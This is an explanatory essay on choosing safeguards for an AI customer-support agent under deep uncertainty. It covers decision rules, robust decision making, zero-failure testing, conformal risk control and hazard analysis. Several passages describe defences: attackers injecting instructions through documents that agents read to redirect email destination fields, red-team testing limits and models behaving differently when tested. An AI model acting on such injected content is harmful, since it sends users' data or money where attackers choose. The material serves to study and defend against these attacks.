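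Hurwicz's rule fails the coin-toss condition when two options have their best payoffs in different states. Suppose there are three possible states. One bet pays 100 in the first state, another pays 100 in the second, and both pay nothing otherwise. If w is 0.75, each bet scores 75. Tossing a coin to choose between them pays 50 on average in each of the first two states and nothing in the third, so the toss scores only 37.5, even though it always leads to one of the two bets that score 75.

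In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) defends equal weighting against the objection that splitting a state can change how it ranks options. He argues that this objection "proves too much", and shows that any plausible rule has the same weakness. Two options that yield (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states are equally good by symmetry. If splitting a state makes no difference, they are still equally good when the second state is split into two identical ones, so that they yield (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). A third option that yields (2, 2, 1) is the second option with the first and last states swapped, so by symmetry these two are also equally good. The third option is therefore no better than the first. But (2, 2, 1) is at least as good as (2, 1, 1) in every state and better in one, so it ought to be better. At least one of the assumptions must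 be rejected, and Gustafsson would reject the assumption that splitting makes no difference.

Gustafsson's proof needs a slightly stronger principle than Milnor's: an option is preferable if it is better in some state and worse in none. Maximin violates this principle because it ranks C equal to a plan that yields 10 in a benign year and 0 otherwise. Gustafsson does not claim to know the right way to divide up states. He considers separating two states whenever some possible act would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

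The theorem shows that every rule has some fault, but the faults differ in size. Leximin, a variant of maximin, breaks ties by looking at the next-worst payoff, and Gustafsson counts it among the rules that are sensitive to how states are split. In the support-agent table, the worst payoffs are all different, so leximin picks C however the analyst divides the states, while equal weighting can pick any of the three options depending on the division. A company that fears manipulation can use these differences to choose a rule. Minimax regret is risky if a vendor can add decoy options, and equal weighting is worse if the person who wants the project approved also writes the list of states.

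### Precaution against catastrophe

Maximin has had its greatest influence on public policy, through arguments for the precautionary principle. In its strong form the principle puts the burden of proof on people who create possible risks, and it requires regulation even if no one can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this version gives no guidance because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

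The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in 2006 that does better. He imagines a choice between two options with unknown odds. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second. Gardiner bases his principle on three conditions under which John Rawls thought maximin reasonable: the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little for anything above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met these conditions.

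Sunstein has defended some precaution of this sort but rejected more of it. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for guarding against worst cases. People sometimes fail to see how much a catastrophic loss weighs even in an ordinary calculation with probabilities, politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and later benefits, and some probabilities are unknown. Only the third reason supports deciding without probabilities. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off, but finds it attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

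In his 2024 essay, Sunstein responds to objections to maximin, including economists' frequent complaint that it makes sense only for someone with an infinite dislike of risk. Their example is a person who turns down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that the example supplies the probabilities the chooser is supposed to lack. This reply works only for complete ignorance. If regulators know that the probability of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still have them act as if the disaster were coming, and in that case the economists' objection has some merit. Sunstein also accepts that complete ignorance is rare in regulation, where officials can usually put some limits on a probability.

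He also takes seriously the objection that the argument risks being trivial. People should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if they can do so while giving up almost nothing, but the disputed cases are those in which precaution requires large sacrifices. He says that removing the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

A chooser can still make a rough comparison using payoffs without probabilities. Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser gives up by avoiding it. Suppose one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for example because lives depend on it. If the difference hardly matters, the second is more attractive because its best outcome is better.

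With the support agent, moving from A to B improves the worst case by 450 units and lowers the result in a benign year by 40, so Sunstein's comparison favours B. Moving from B to C improves the worst case by only 50 and lowers the result by 60 in a benign year or 40 in a year of odd inputs. Unless a loss of 50 would close the company, the case for C is weak. Minimax regret, which also measures what is lost by choosing each option, selects B too. That choice will often suit a company better than maximin's.

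The zeros for C leave out the harm that can follow from doing nothing. If the company keeps its human support staff, attackers can deceive them as well. Suppose this would cost 80 in a year with an attack. Maximin then selects B instead of C, because B's worst case is now the least bad. So maximin does not always favour doing nothing, and it seems to only when the table omits the costs of doing nothing. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from an American think tank, asks AI regulators to weigh the worst case of releasing a system against the worst case of not releasing it, including the benefits that people would then go without. It says regulators should intervene when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but gives no way to recognise that point.

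When both options in such a comparison could lead to catastrophe, maximin favours whichever option's catastrophe has been described less vividly. Gardiner tries to prevent this by requiring that threats be credible. But as Sunstein observes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is a judgement about its probability. People can also take a threat too seriously. Gardiner thought maximin suited genetically modified crops, and Elster argued similarly about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. They should make people more careful about claiming that maximin suits the next technology.

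### Info-gap analysis

Sometimes the payoffs alone are enough to decide. Sunstein notes that if a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it whatever the probabilities within that range. This breakeven analysis doesn't help when the range includes both gains and losses. In that case, the company can ask how wrong its best guess could be before an option became unacceptable.

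Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed info-gap analysis to answer that question. It needs a best estimate, a minimum acceptable result and a way to measure error in the estimate. It puts no probability on errors of different sizes and sets no upper limit on them. Suppose the company's best estimate is a 2% probability of attack, and it requires an average payoff of at least r. Then

robustness of an option = the largest h for which its payoff is at least r at every attack probability within h of 2%

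As in the earlier calculation with ranges, the average payoff is 84 − 584a for A and 56 − 106a for B, where a is the probability of attack. Setting each equal to r gives the highest probability of attack at which that option still averages at least r.

| Required average payoff | A tolerates up to | B tolerates up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 52.8% |
| 30 | 9.2% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
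| 60 | 4.1% | fails at any probability |

If the company only needs to avoid a loss, B can withstand an error of about 51 percentage points in the estimate, against 12 points for A. C never makes a loss, but it cannot meet any requirement above zero. If the company must earn 60 to justify the project, B falls short even if the estimate is correct, and A meets the target only if attacks are no more than about twice as likely as estimated. A manager who sees the table might well decide that a target of 60 is too fragile and settle for 30. The expected values at 2%, about 72 for A and 54 for B, favor A but don't show how vulnerable it is to an error in the estimate.

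The method can also be used to calculate how much lower than estimated the attack probability must be for an option to reach a target. A would earn 80 on average only if the probability were 0.7% or less, at least 1.3 percentage points below the estimate, and B can't earn 80 at any probability.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap analysis for years. He argues that it is Wald's maximin under another name, because it looks for the lowest payoff at each size of error, and that it tests only values near the estimate. Its users say they face severe uncertainty, so the estimate may be a wild guess, and testing near it would then reveal little about what happens elsewhere.

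Ben-Haim replies that ordinary worst-case analysis requires someone to say how bad things can get, and that his method is for people who cannot. They can start from an estimate, even a poor one, say what result they need, and compare options by how wrong the estimate could be before each option failed to deliver that result.

Sniedovich is right that the calculation contains a worst-case test. How much it matters that the test is local depends on the problem. It does not matter for the table, where the limits of 14.4% and 52.8% would be the same if the company had started from an estimate of 1% or 10%, because the payoffs fall steadily as attacks become more likely.

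Info-gap analysis can lead to a harmful choice. Suppose the company expects staff to have 2,000 agent actions a day to approve and is comparing two staffing plans. The first works for up to 8,000 actions and fails above that. The second works for up to 50,000, except between 5,000 and 6,000, when there is too much work for one shift but not enough for the agency to send another. Info-gap analysis ranks the first plan higher because it tolerates an error of 6,000 in the estimate, while the second tolerates an error of 3,000. If the estimate was a guess, most people would prefer the second plan. To discover that the second plan works above 6,000, the company has to test the plans across the whole range.

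### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, in which an analyst works through a loop to test plans across a range of futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the method as using computers to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions.

1. Propose one or more plans, list the quantities that nobody can predict, and build a model that calculates how each plan would turn out. Decide what counts as failure.
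2. Run every plan through thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the unknown quantities.
3. Search the results for conditions that the failures have in common. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

The company could do this for option B. Suppose it knows neither the probability of an attack nor the loss from one. It lets the probability vary from 0 to 40% and the loss vary from 0 to 400 units, instead of fixing the loss at 50. B fails if its average payoff is below zero. With 10,000 futures spread evenly over both ranges, B fails in about 3,800.

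The next step is to describe those failures in words a manager can use. Analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, which starts with the full ranges and trims away thin slices until most of the remaining futures are failures. Here a suitable description would be "the probability of attack is above 20% and the loss is above 200". B fails in 99% of the futures that fit this description, and these futures include two thirds of all B's failures. The other failures come from combinations such as a moderate probability and a very large loss.

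Since B fails only when both conditions hold, the company can reduce failures by addressing either one. Suppose a ceiling on refunds and account access would limit any loss to 100 units and cost 6 units a year. With the ceiling, B fails in about 1,600 futures instead of 3,800, and the probability of attack is above 32% in all of those 1,600.

The useful result is the description of when the plan fails. The share of futures in which it fails, 3,800 out of 10,000, is not a 38% chance of failure, because it depends on the ranges and the even spacing. If the company had let losses range up to 800 units, more of the futures would have been failures, though nothing about the world would have changed. Treating the share as a probability is equal weighting again, and it depends in the same way on how someone drew up the list.

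The company must still judge, at the end, whether attacks that frequent and that costly are likely enough to justify paying 6 units a year. But that judgement concerns one danger and one expense, and people who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on the ceiling. This is an advantage over starting with an argument about the probability. However, the method needs a model, which the four simple rules do not. If the model omits how attackers respond to the ceiling, none of its ten thousand runs will account for that response.

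*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models side by side for this reason, and also argues for involving the people affected in working out the solutions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) presents the method as a way to compare plans on several objectives as well as in many scenarios. For example, the company could record its customers' losses separately from its own and see whether a plan that protects its income also protects its customers.

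### Plans with preset triggers

A plan can change during the year. Dynamic adaptive planning, which is often used with robust decision making, starts with a plan that works in most futures and adds *signposts*, which are things to monitor. Each signpost has a trigger value at which the planners make a change they prepared earlier. The company might launch the agent with human approval and commit to making the agent read-only if more than five attempts to deceive it get past the filters in one week. It could also plan to stop requiring approval for refunds under $20 after six quiet months.

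*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, an essay that proposes such methods for AI governance, illustrates the combination with the board game Othello. A player who plans for the opponent's most likely sequence of moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. Another player tests two strategies in a few billion simulated games. Always turning over the most pieces does very badly. Keeping as many moves open as possible does better but tends to fail in the endgame. This player therefore starts with the second strategy, marks the endgame as a signpost, and has helpers prepare a response for it during the game.

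Triggers work only if the warning comes before the harm. In the futures where B still fails after the company adds its ceiling, attacks are frequent, so a count of failed attempts might well give warning, but not if the first serious attempt succeeded. The essay describes the same weakness for governments. Where everyone keeps intelligence secret for as long as possible, a signpost may be visible only when it is already time to act, and planners then need to have prepared for many events that never happen. That preparation is expensive, so planners have to balance it against the hope of an early warning.

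So far, people have mostly proposed using these methods for AI rather than used them. The essay, which cites work from 2026, recommends that think tanks test their policies against tens of thousands of simulated futures, including versions of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with different outcomes for its chip factories. Its author knew of no one doing this for AI governance. *Rebooting AI Governance* also proposes applying methods for deep uncertainty to policy on very advanced AI. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023) calls for adaptive policy in New Zealand. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) draws on the same field to address a different problem, which is that governments and companies are asking language models for help with plans whose uncertainties the models may also be unable to handle. Nobody appears to have published a completed robust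 decision making study of an AI policy or product.

Analysts have used the method for real decisions elsewhere, such as in the US Bureau of Reclamation's 2012 study of the Colorado River, so the lack of examples does not show that it would fail. But a river model is based on decades of measured flows and well-understood physics, and there would be much less to base a model on for how people attack a support agent or how states respond to a blockade. The essay's author expects that careful policy experts would notice seriously bad advice from a flawed model, and worries more that several think tanks might adapt the same flawed model. The think tanks would then tend to fail in the same futures, whereas today they make different mistakes, which leaves some of them prepared.

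## The case for statistical limits that hold for any distribution

A company that cannot say how often its support agent will fail can still run the agent on thousands of sample cases and count the failures. Some statisticians think that is enough, because their methods use such counts to limit the error rate without assuming anything about the model or the distribution of cases, except that test and future cases are exchangeable.

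Sampling can show how often the agent makes mistakes with ordinary customers, but not how likely an attack is next year, because nobody can sample future years.

### Tests without a failure

The simplest limit comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean cases is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 clean cases can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 0.1%. At a confidence level c,

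upper limit = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 as the number of trials without a failure needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%. A limit of 1% requires 299 such trials, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

A limit of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure, and someone would have to check them all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any maximum number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a test that finds no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem applies to whatever event the testers count. If they also count borderline replies, the event is more common and the test may be long enough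 to measure it, but the company must then work out how borderline replies relate to real harm.

The 95% is a property of the test, not of the system being tested, so about five of every 100 systems that each fail 0.1% of the time would pass. If a developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer could release that one with no recorded failures. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers a related case, in which developers have already tuned a system to pass.

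The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method made no false detections among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false detections. That was below the preset tolerance of 20%, but the paper does not extend the limit to classes of component missing from the test. Types of failure that no tester has seen need a separate estimate, such as the one in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026).

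*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for estimating failure rates that are too low to measure by counting failures. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model misbehaves, which may be far too small to detect in a single trial. It then extends the trend in the highest of these probabilities to the number of queries expected in use. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. If the trend continued, the worst of a million queries would have a chance of one in 100. Unlike the clean-test limit, this forecast is not guaranteed for every distribution, because it depends on the trend continuing. It also accounts for use involving more queries than the test, but not different kinds of query.

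### Conformal risk control

Operators can reduce a system's failures by letting it do less, and conformal risk control is a way to decide how much less. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to losses other than leaving out the right answer. The steps for the support agent are as follows.

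1. Define a loss that cannot exceed some maximum, B. Here the loss is 1 if the agent takes a wrong action without asking staff and 0 otherwise, so B is 1.
2. Find a safety setting that can only lower the loss as it becomes stricter. Suppose a checking program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. The agent carries out actions that score below a cutoff and sends the rest to staff. Lowering the cutoff can't add any wrong actions to those the agent takes alone.
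3. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in building the checker, and have people label the wrong actions.
4. Use the least strict setting for which

(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 cases and a target of 2%, the left side is the number of failures plus one, divided by 1,000, so the company can accept at most 19 failures. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

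| Cutoff | Failures in 999 cases | (Failures + 1) / 1,000 | Actions sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41 | 4.2% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 2.8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 2.0% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.9% | 34% |

The company would use a cutoff of 0.5.

The extra failure stands for the next case, which the company has not seen yet. If the company could see that case too, it could choose the least strict setting with at most 20 failures among all 1,000 cases. Since the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the last, so the probability that the last one fails would be at most 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The actual rule counts the unseen case as a failure, which makes its setting at least as strict, so the 2% limit still holds. It holds even if the checker is poor, although staff will then have more actions to review.

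The rule is also not needlessly strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the average loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target, so here it is between 1.8% and 2%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn and all the cases that might come next, but the company has only one calibration set. If the risk scores have no ties, about 47% of calibration sets of this size lead to a cutoff with a true failure rate above 2%, and one in 20 leads to a rate above about 2.8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this variation in a system that answers questions people typed into a search engine. They calibrated it on 2,500 questions with a target loss of 0.3. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

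*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for a company that wants assurance about its own calibration set. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the setting selected using the calibration data has a true failure rate within the target. For each setting, the company tests the hypothesis that the true failure rate is above the target, and keeps only the settings where it can reject that hypothesis. Under an exact binomial test, a setting can have at most 12 failures in 999 cases, compared with 19 under the conformal rule.

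Testing more settings makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the company divides the 5% chance of error equally among 20 settings, the allowance falls from 12 failures to eight. It can keep the allowance at 12 by testing from the strictest setting to the least strict and stopping at the first one that fails. Learn then Test requires independent cases drawn from one distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability, but it does not require stricter settings to have lower losses.

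Stricter settings sometimes do more harm. If the loss also counted customers who suffer while they wait for staff, lowering the cutoff might increase the loss, and the conformal rule could then miss its target by a wide margin. Assigning each case its highest loss at any stricter setting restores the guarantee but can make the system very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss, which is less cautious but guarantees the target only as the number of cases grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really needs stability, meaning that adding or removing one case has little effect on the outcome.

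A good average can also hide a bad result for one group of cases. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fill in fields such as the recipient and text of an email, while attackers try to influence them through documents the agents read. Destination fields, which determine where something goes, made up about 12% of the total. If all the failures fell in those fields, a 1% limit on the overall failure rate would allow a rate of about 8% there. On one benchmark, a system with an overall limit of 10% had a failure rate of 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked destination field.

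The guarantee is weakest for rare and very costly harms. A loss that counts every wrong action as 1 gives a mistaken $5 refund the same weight as a leak of every account. The company could measure the loss in dollars, but B would then be the cost of the worst case. If that is $1 million, the term B/(n + 1) is $1,000 with 999 calibration cases, so the company cannot guarantee an average loss below $1,000 a case even if it saw no failures. To guarantee $1 a case, it would need about a million calibration cases.

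### Refused questions, shortened answers and blocked actions

A system can meet almost any error target by doing less, so researchers testing language models have to report how much useful work the models still do.

The simplest way for a model to do less is to refuse questions. If a model gets a share μ of questions wrong, and at most a share α of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated this minimum for five small open-weight models. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they were wrong 44% of the time, so they would have to refuse at least 38% of questions to meet a 10% target. This minimum assumes they refuse only questions they would have got wrong. Out of 100 questions, refusing 38 of the 44 they would get wrong leaves 62 answers, six of them wrong. On NQ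 Open, a harder set of search questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, and the minimum for the same target was 78%. Stronger models would have lower minimums.

Real confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. At strict targets, the most sensitive of Kotte's three statistical tests certified a cutoff in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Of the methods compared in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), the one with the best average result still got only 75% of the answers it gave correct.

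For longer answers, a system can delete only the doubtful claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) credits Mohri and Hashimoto with this approach, and Chen, Chen and colleagues set out the steps in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). A program splits each calibration answer into claims and scores them. For each answer, the analyst finds the lowest cutoff that leaves no false claims. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the system uses the 90th lowest of these cutoffs. It then deletes the claims in a new answer that score at or below that cutoff and joins the rest into a paragraph.

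An answer with no claims left counts as a success, because it contains nothing false. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) shows how often this happens in systems that search for documents before they answer. At a target of 95%, 17% to 60% of answers had any content left, depending on the model and dataset, and the systems kept 11% to 43% of claims. Among the answers with content, 89% to 96% were fully supported by the evidence. Suppose 100 questions produce 17 answers with content, and two of those include an unsupported claim. The success rate is 98% across all questions but 88% among the answers with content.

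Some guarantees are even further from what a user would want. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a method may guarantee only that a *set* of replies contains an acceptable one. To limit errors among the answers users see, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence limit on that error rate and uses it to set the cutoff.

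For agents, the system can stop individual actions. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each tap or typed entry that a phone-operating agent proposed. Over 1,075 proposed steps, with a target of 5%, the agent carried out 90% of the steps. Steps that were both harmful and carried out made up 2.4% of all proposed steps, or 2.7% of those carried out. A low rate per step can still mean a high rate per task. At 2.4% per step, if harmful steps occurred independently, a task of 20 steps would include at least one about 39% of the time.

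This is weak evidence that the method meets its target. The paper describes the 1,075 steps both as a calibration pool and as a holdout set, so the 2.4% may not come from an independent test. In another comparison at the same cutoff, Feng and colleagues report that 5.7% of steps were harmful and carried out, which is above the target.

Rahman and colleagues gave each type of field its own cutoff and replayed recorded runs of six models under attack. With a target of 2% for destination fields, the failure rate was at most 0.3%. Without any defence, the agents completed 35% of their tasks. This fell to 10% when the system rejected every action with a flagged field, and to 25% when it replaced flagged fields with trusted values. The system blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields. A simpler defence without a statistical guarantee also rejected flagged actions, but the agents completed 27% of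 their tasks and 2% of attacks succeeded. These figures may overstate how much the defences reduce task completion, because an agent in a recorded run can't try another approach after a block.

The guarantee for each type of field also needs enough examples of that type. With n examples, the lowest possible target is 1/(n + 1). The calibration sets had at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, too few for any target below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues had to pool these fields with other high-risk types, so the guarantee applies to the pool but not to credentials alone.

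### When the data change

Exchangeability can break if customers, documents or attackers' methods change, or if the model behaves differently when tested. After calibration, the company can also break it by changing how the model runs, even if the tasks stay the same, as *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) explains.

The effect can be large. When Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, the systems missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Chen and colleagues calibrated a claim filter on answers from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. That share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought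 the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

Researchers have extended the methods to changing data, but each extension needs another assumption in place of exchangeability. If only the mix of cases changes, the company can give more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that will become more common. Suppose 800 of its 999 cases are refund requests, with 10 failures, and 199 are order changes, with nine. The 19 failures just meet the 2% target. If the company expects half of next year's cases to be order changes, it multiplies each refund case by 0.625 and each order change by 2.5. The weighted failure rate is about 3%, so the company needs a stricter cutoff. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the weights are correct and each kind of case still fails as often as before. Feng and colleagues estimate such weights from how often people use each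 app, and do not claim the exact guarantee unless these assumptions hold.

The company could instead put a limit on the total change. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a fixed cutoff has a failure rate of at most 2% on the old data and the distance to the new data is at most 5 percentage points, the failure rate on the new data is at most 7%. This bound holds for any kind of change, but the company has to know the distance, which it can rarely measure without data from the new conditions.

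A third approach is to adjust the cutoff after each case. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method of this kind, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. With a target of 2%, the company might tighten the cutoff by 98 small steps after each failure and loosen it by two after each success. These steps balance when one case in 50 fails, so the long-run failure rate stays close to 2% unless the cutoff reaches the end of its range. The company must find out about failures promptly, since a wrong refund that nobody reports would loosen the cutoff. It must also be able to withstand the failures that happen while the cutoff adjusts, so the method doesn't suit harms that could close the company.

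Kotte found that online adjustment also missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. But the rule as printed in the paper loosens the cutoff after an error, when it should tighten it, so the result provides little evidence about the method.

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new conditions. Rahman and colleagues tried this with attacks that no longer left the attacker's exact wording in the text the agent read. A cutoff fixed in advance had an average failure rate of 4.8% in destination fields, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating with examples of the new attacks cut the average failure rate to 0.04%, but the checker could barely recognise these attacks, so the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. An adaptive adversary could force the company to recalibrate with new labelled examples after every change of method before the guarantee applied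 again.

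## The case for hazard analysis and protective design

Some safeguards, unlike a statistical limit, keep working when attackers change their methods. If the refund software rejects any payment above $50, the support agent cannot pay out $5,000 in one transaction, whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or an unforeseen message. The company doesn't need to list every possible cause or know how often each will occur.

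Gutfraind and Bier argue that many safeguards in engineering, medicine and military planning have this property, and that people who build LLM-based systems should borrow them. Engineers build lifts and aircraft to bear more than the expected load, so they do not have to predict exactly how people will use them. Gutfraind and Bier (2023) made the case earlier in *Risk, Uncertainty and AI*. They accepted that rough probabilities of an AI catastrophe may help governments decide on measures such as a moratorium, but thought these figures were of little use to an engineer who has to make a particular product safe.

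The argument holds better for unforeseen causes of harm than for unforeseen kinds of harm. The $50 limit restricts each overpayment, whatever its cause, but it doesn't stop an agent from revealing a customer's address. A patient attacker could also still take $5,000 through a hundred refunds of $50. The company therefore has to look for hazards before it can choose protections.

Deciding how much to pay for a safeguard is also harder without probabilities. Suppose tighter limits on the fully autonomous agent (A) would reduce its loss in an attack by 400 units but cost 10 units a year in lost business. The limits are worth adopting if the annual probability of an attack is above 2.5%. A company that has no idea of the probability might still adopt them, because the loss avoided is 40 times the cost. If they cost 100 units a year, the threshold would be 25% and the case for them would be much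 weaker. Gutfraind and Bier partly concede this difficulty. They recommend their strategies for new applications with little data, and expect that probabilistic methods may lead to more cost-effective safeguards once data accumulate.

### FMEA and HAZOP

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes the parts of a system one at a time and works out how each could fail, why, and what the failure would do to the rest. For example, the support agent's search for company policies might fetch last year's refund policy because nobody deleted the old file, and the agent would then promise a customer money that the company does not owe. The analyst records the failure, its cause and its effect in a spreadsheet. In its guidance, NASA adapts the procedure by substituting software components for hardware, and notes that it requires a fairly detailed design.

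*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of FMEA in which the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. This version still needs probabilities, because a probability score of 1 stands for 0.01% and a score of 5 for 50%. It also shares the fault that Kaplan and Garrick found in averages, since a rare, severe failure can get the same number as a common, minor one. For example, a leak of every account (severity 5, probability 1) ranks level with a trivial misquotation (severity 1, probability 5) if both are equally easy to detect. The printed detectability scale also reverses the usual convention by giving the highest score to the failures that existing checks are most likely to catch, which moves them up the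 list.

A company that doesn't know how often failures occur can leave out that number and rank them by severity. FMEA is still awkward to apply to a language model, because it deals with one cause at a time. The entry for the model might be "produces wrong text", which could have a different effect through each tool the agent can use.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method common in the process industries, starts from the design specification. A team of five or six specialists from different disciplines goes through it and considers how the system could depart from it. Suppose the specification requires the support agent to refund the purchase price to the card the customer used. The team would consider a refund of more than the price, a refund to another card and a refund for goods that were never returned, and would trace the causes and consequences of each. A specification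 can cover the agent's refunds, but nobody can write one that covers everything the agent might say to a customer.

### STPA applied to the support agent

FMEA can miss accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is meant to catch them. Its users treat safety as a control problem and examine who or what can give a command, on what information, and when the command would do harm. Thomas (2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can help anticipate. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is a guide to using the method on real systems. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) summarise STPA's four steps in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*.

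The first step is to define losses and hazards. A loss is something that stakeholders want to avoid, such as stolen money or exposed personal data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as someone other than the account holder being able to see account details. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests finding an agent's losses by listing everyone it affects, writing down what each of them values and turning each value into its opposite. The list includes people who never use the system. For the support agent, this might include someone whose stolen card a fraudster used to place an order.

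The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram that shows who commands what and what information comes back. Managers set the refund policy, the agent sends commands to the refund, account and order software, and staff approve or reject some of those commands. The diagram can make missing connections obvious. For example, if staff see only the agent's summary of a case, the diagram has no arrow from the account records to the people who approve refunds.

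In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some context. The analyst checks every command for each of the four kinds.

| Kind of unsafe action | Command to pay a refund | Command to open a customer's account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command | A customer who returned faulty goods gets no money | The agent misses a fraud warning in the account and changes an order |
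| The agent gives it and causes a hazard | The company pays for goods that nobody returned | A stranger learns the customer's address |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The money goes out before staff inspect the goods | The account opens before the identity check |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because a payment is a single event | The account is still open when the next customer writes |

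The fourth step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain how such things could happen. Suppose the refund software pays a customer but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent has instructions to make sure customers receive their money, so it sends the command again and the company pays twice. Both the agent and the refund software have worked as designed. The company can prevent this by having the refund software reject a second payment for the same order.

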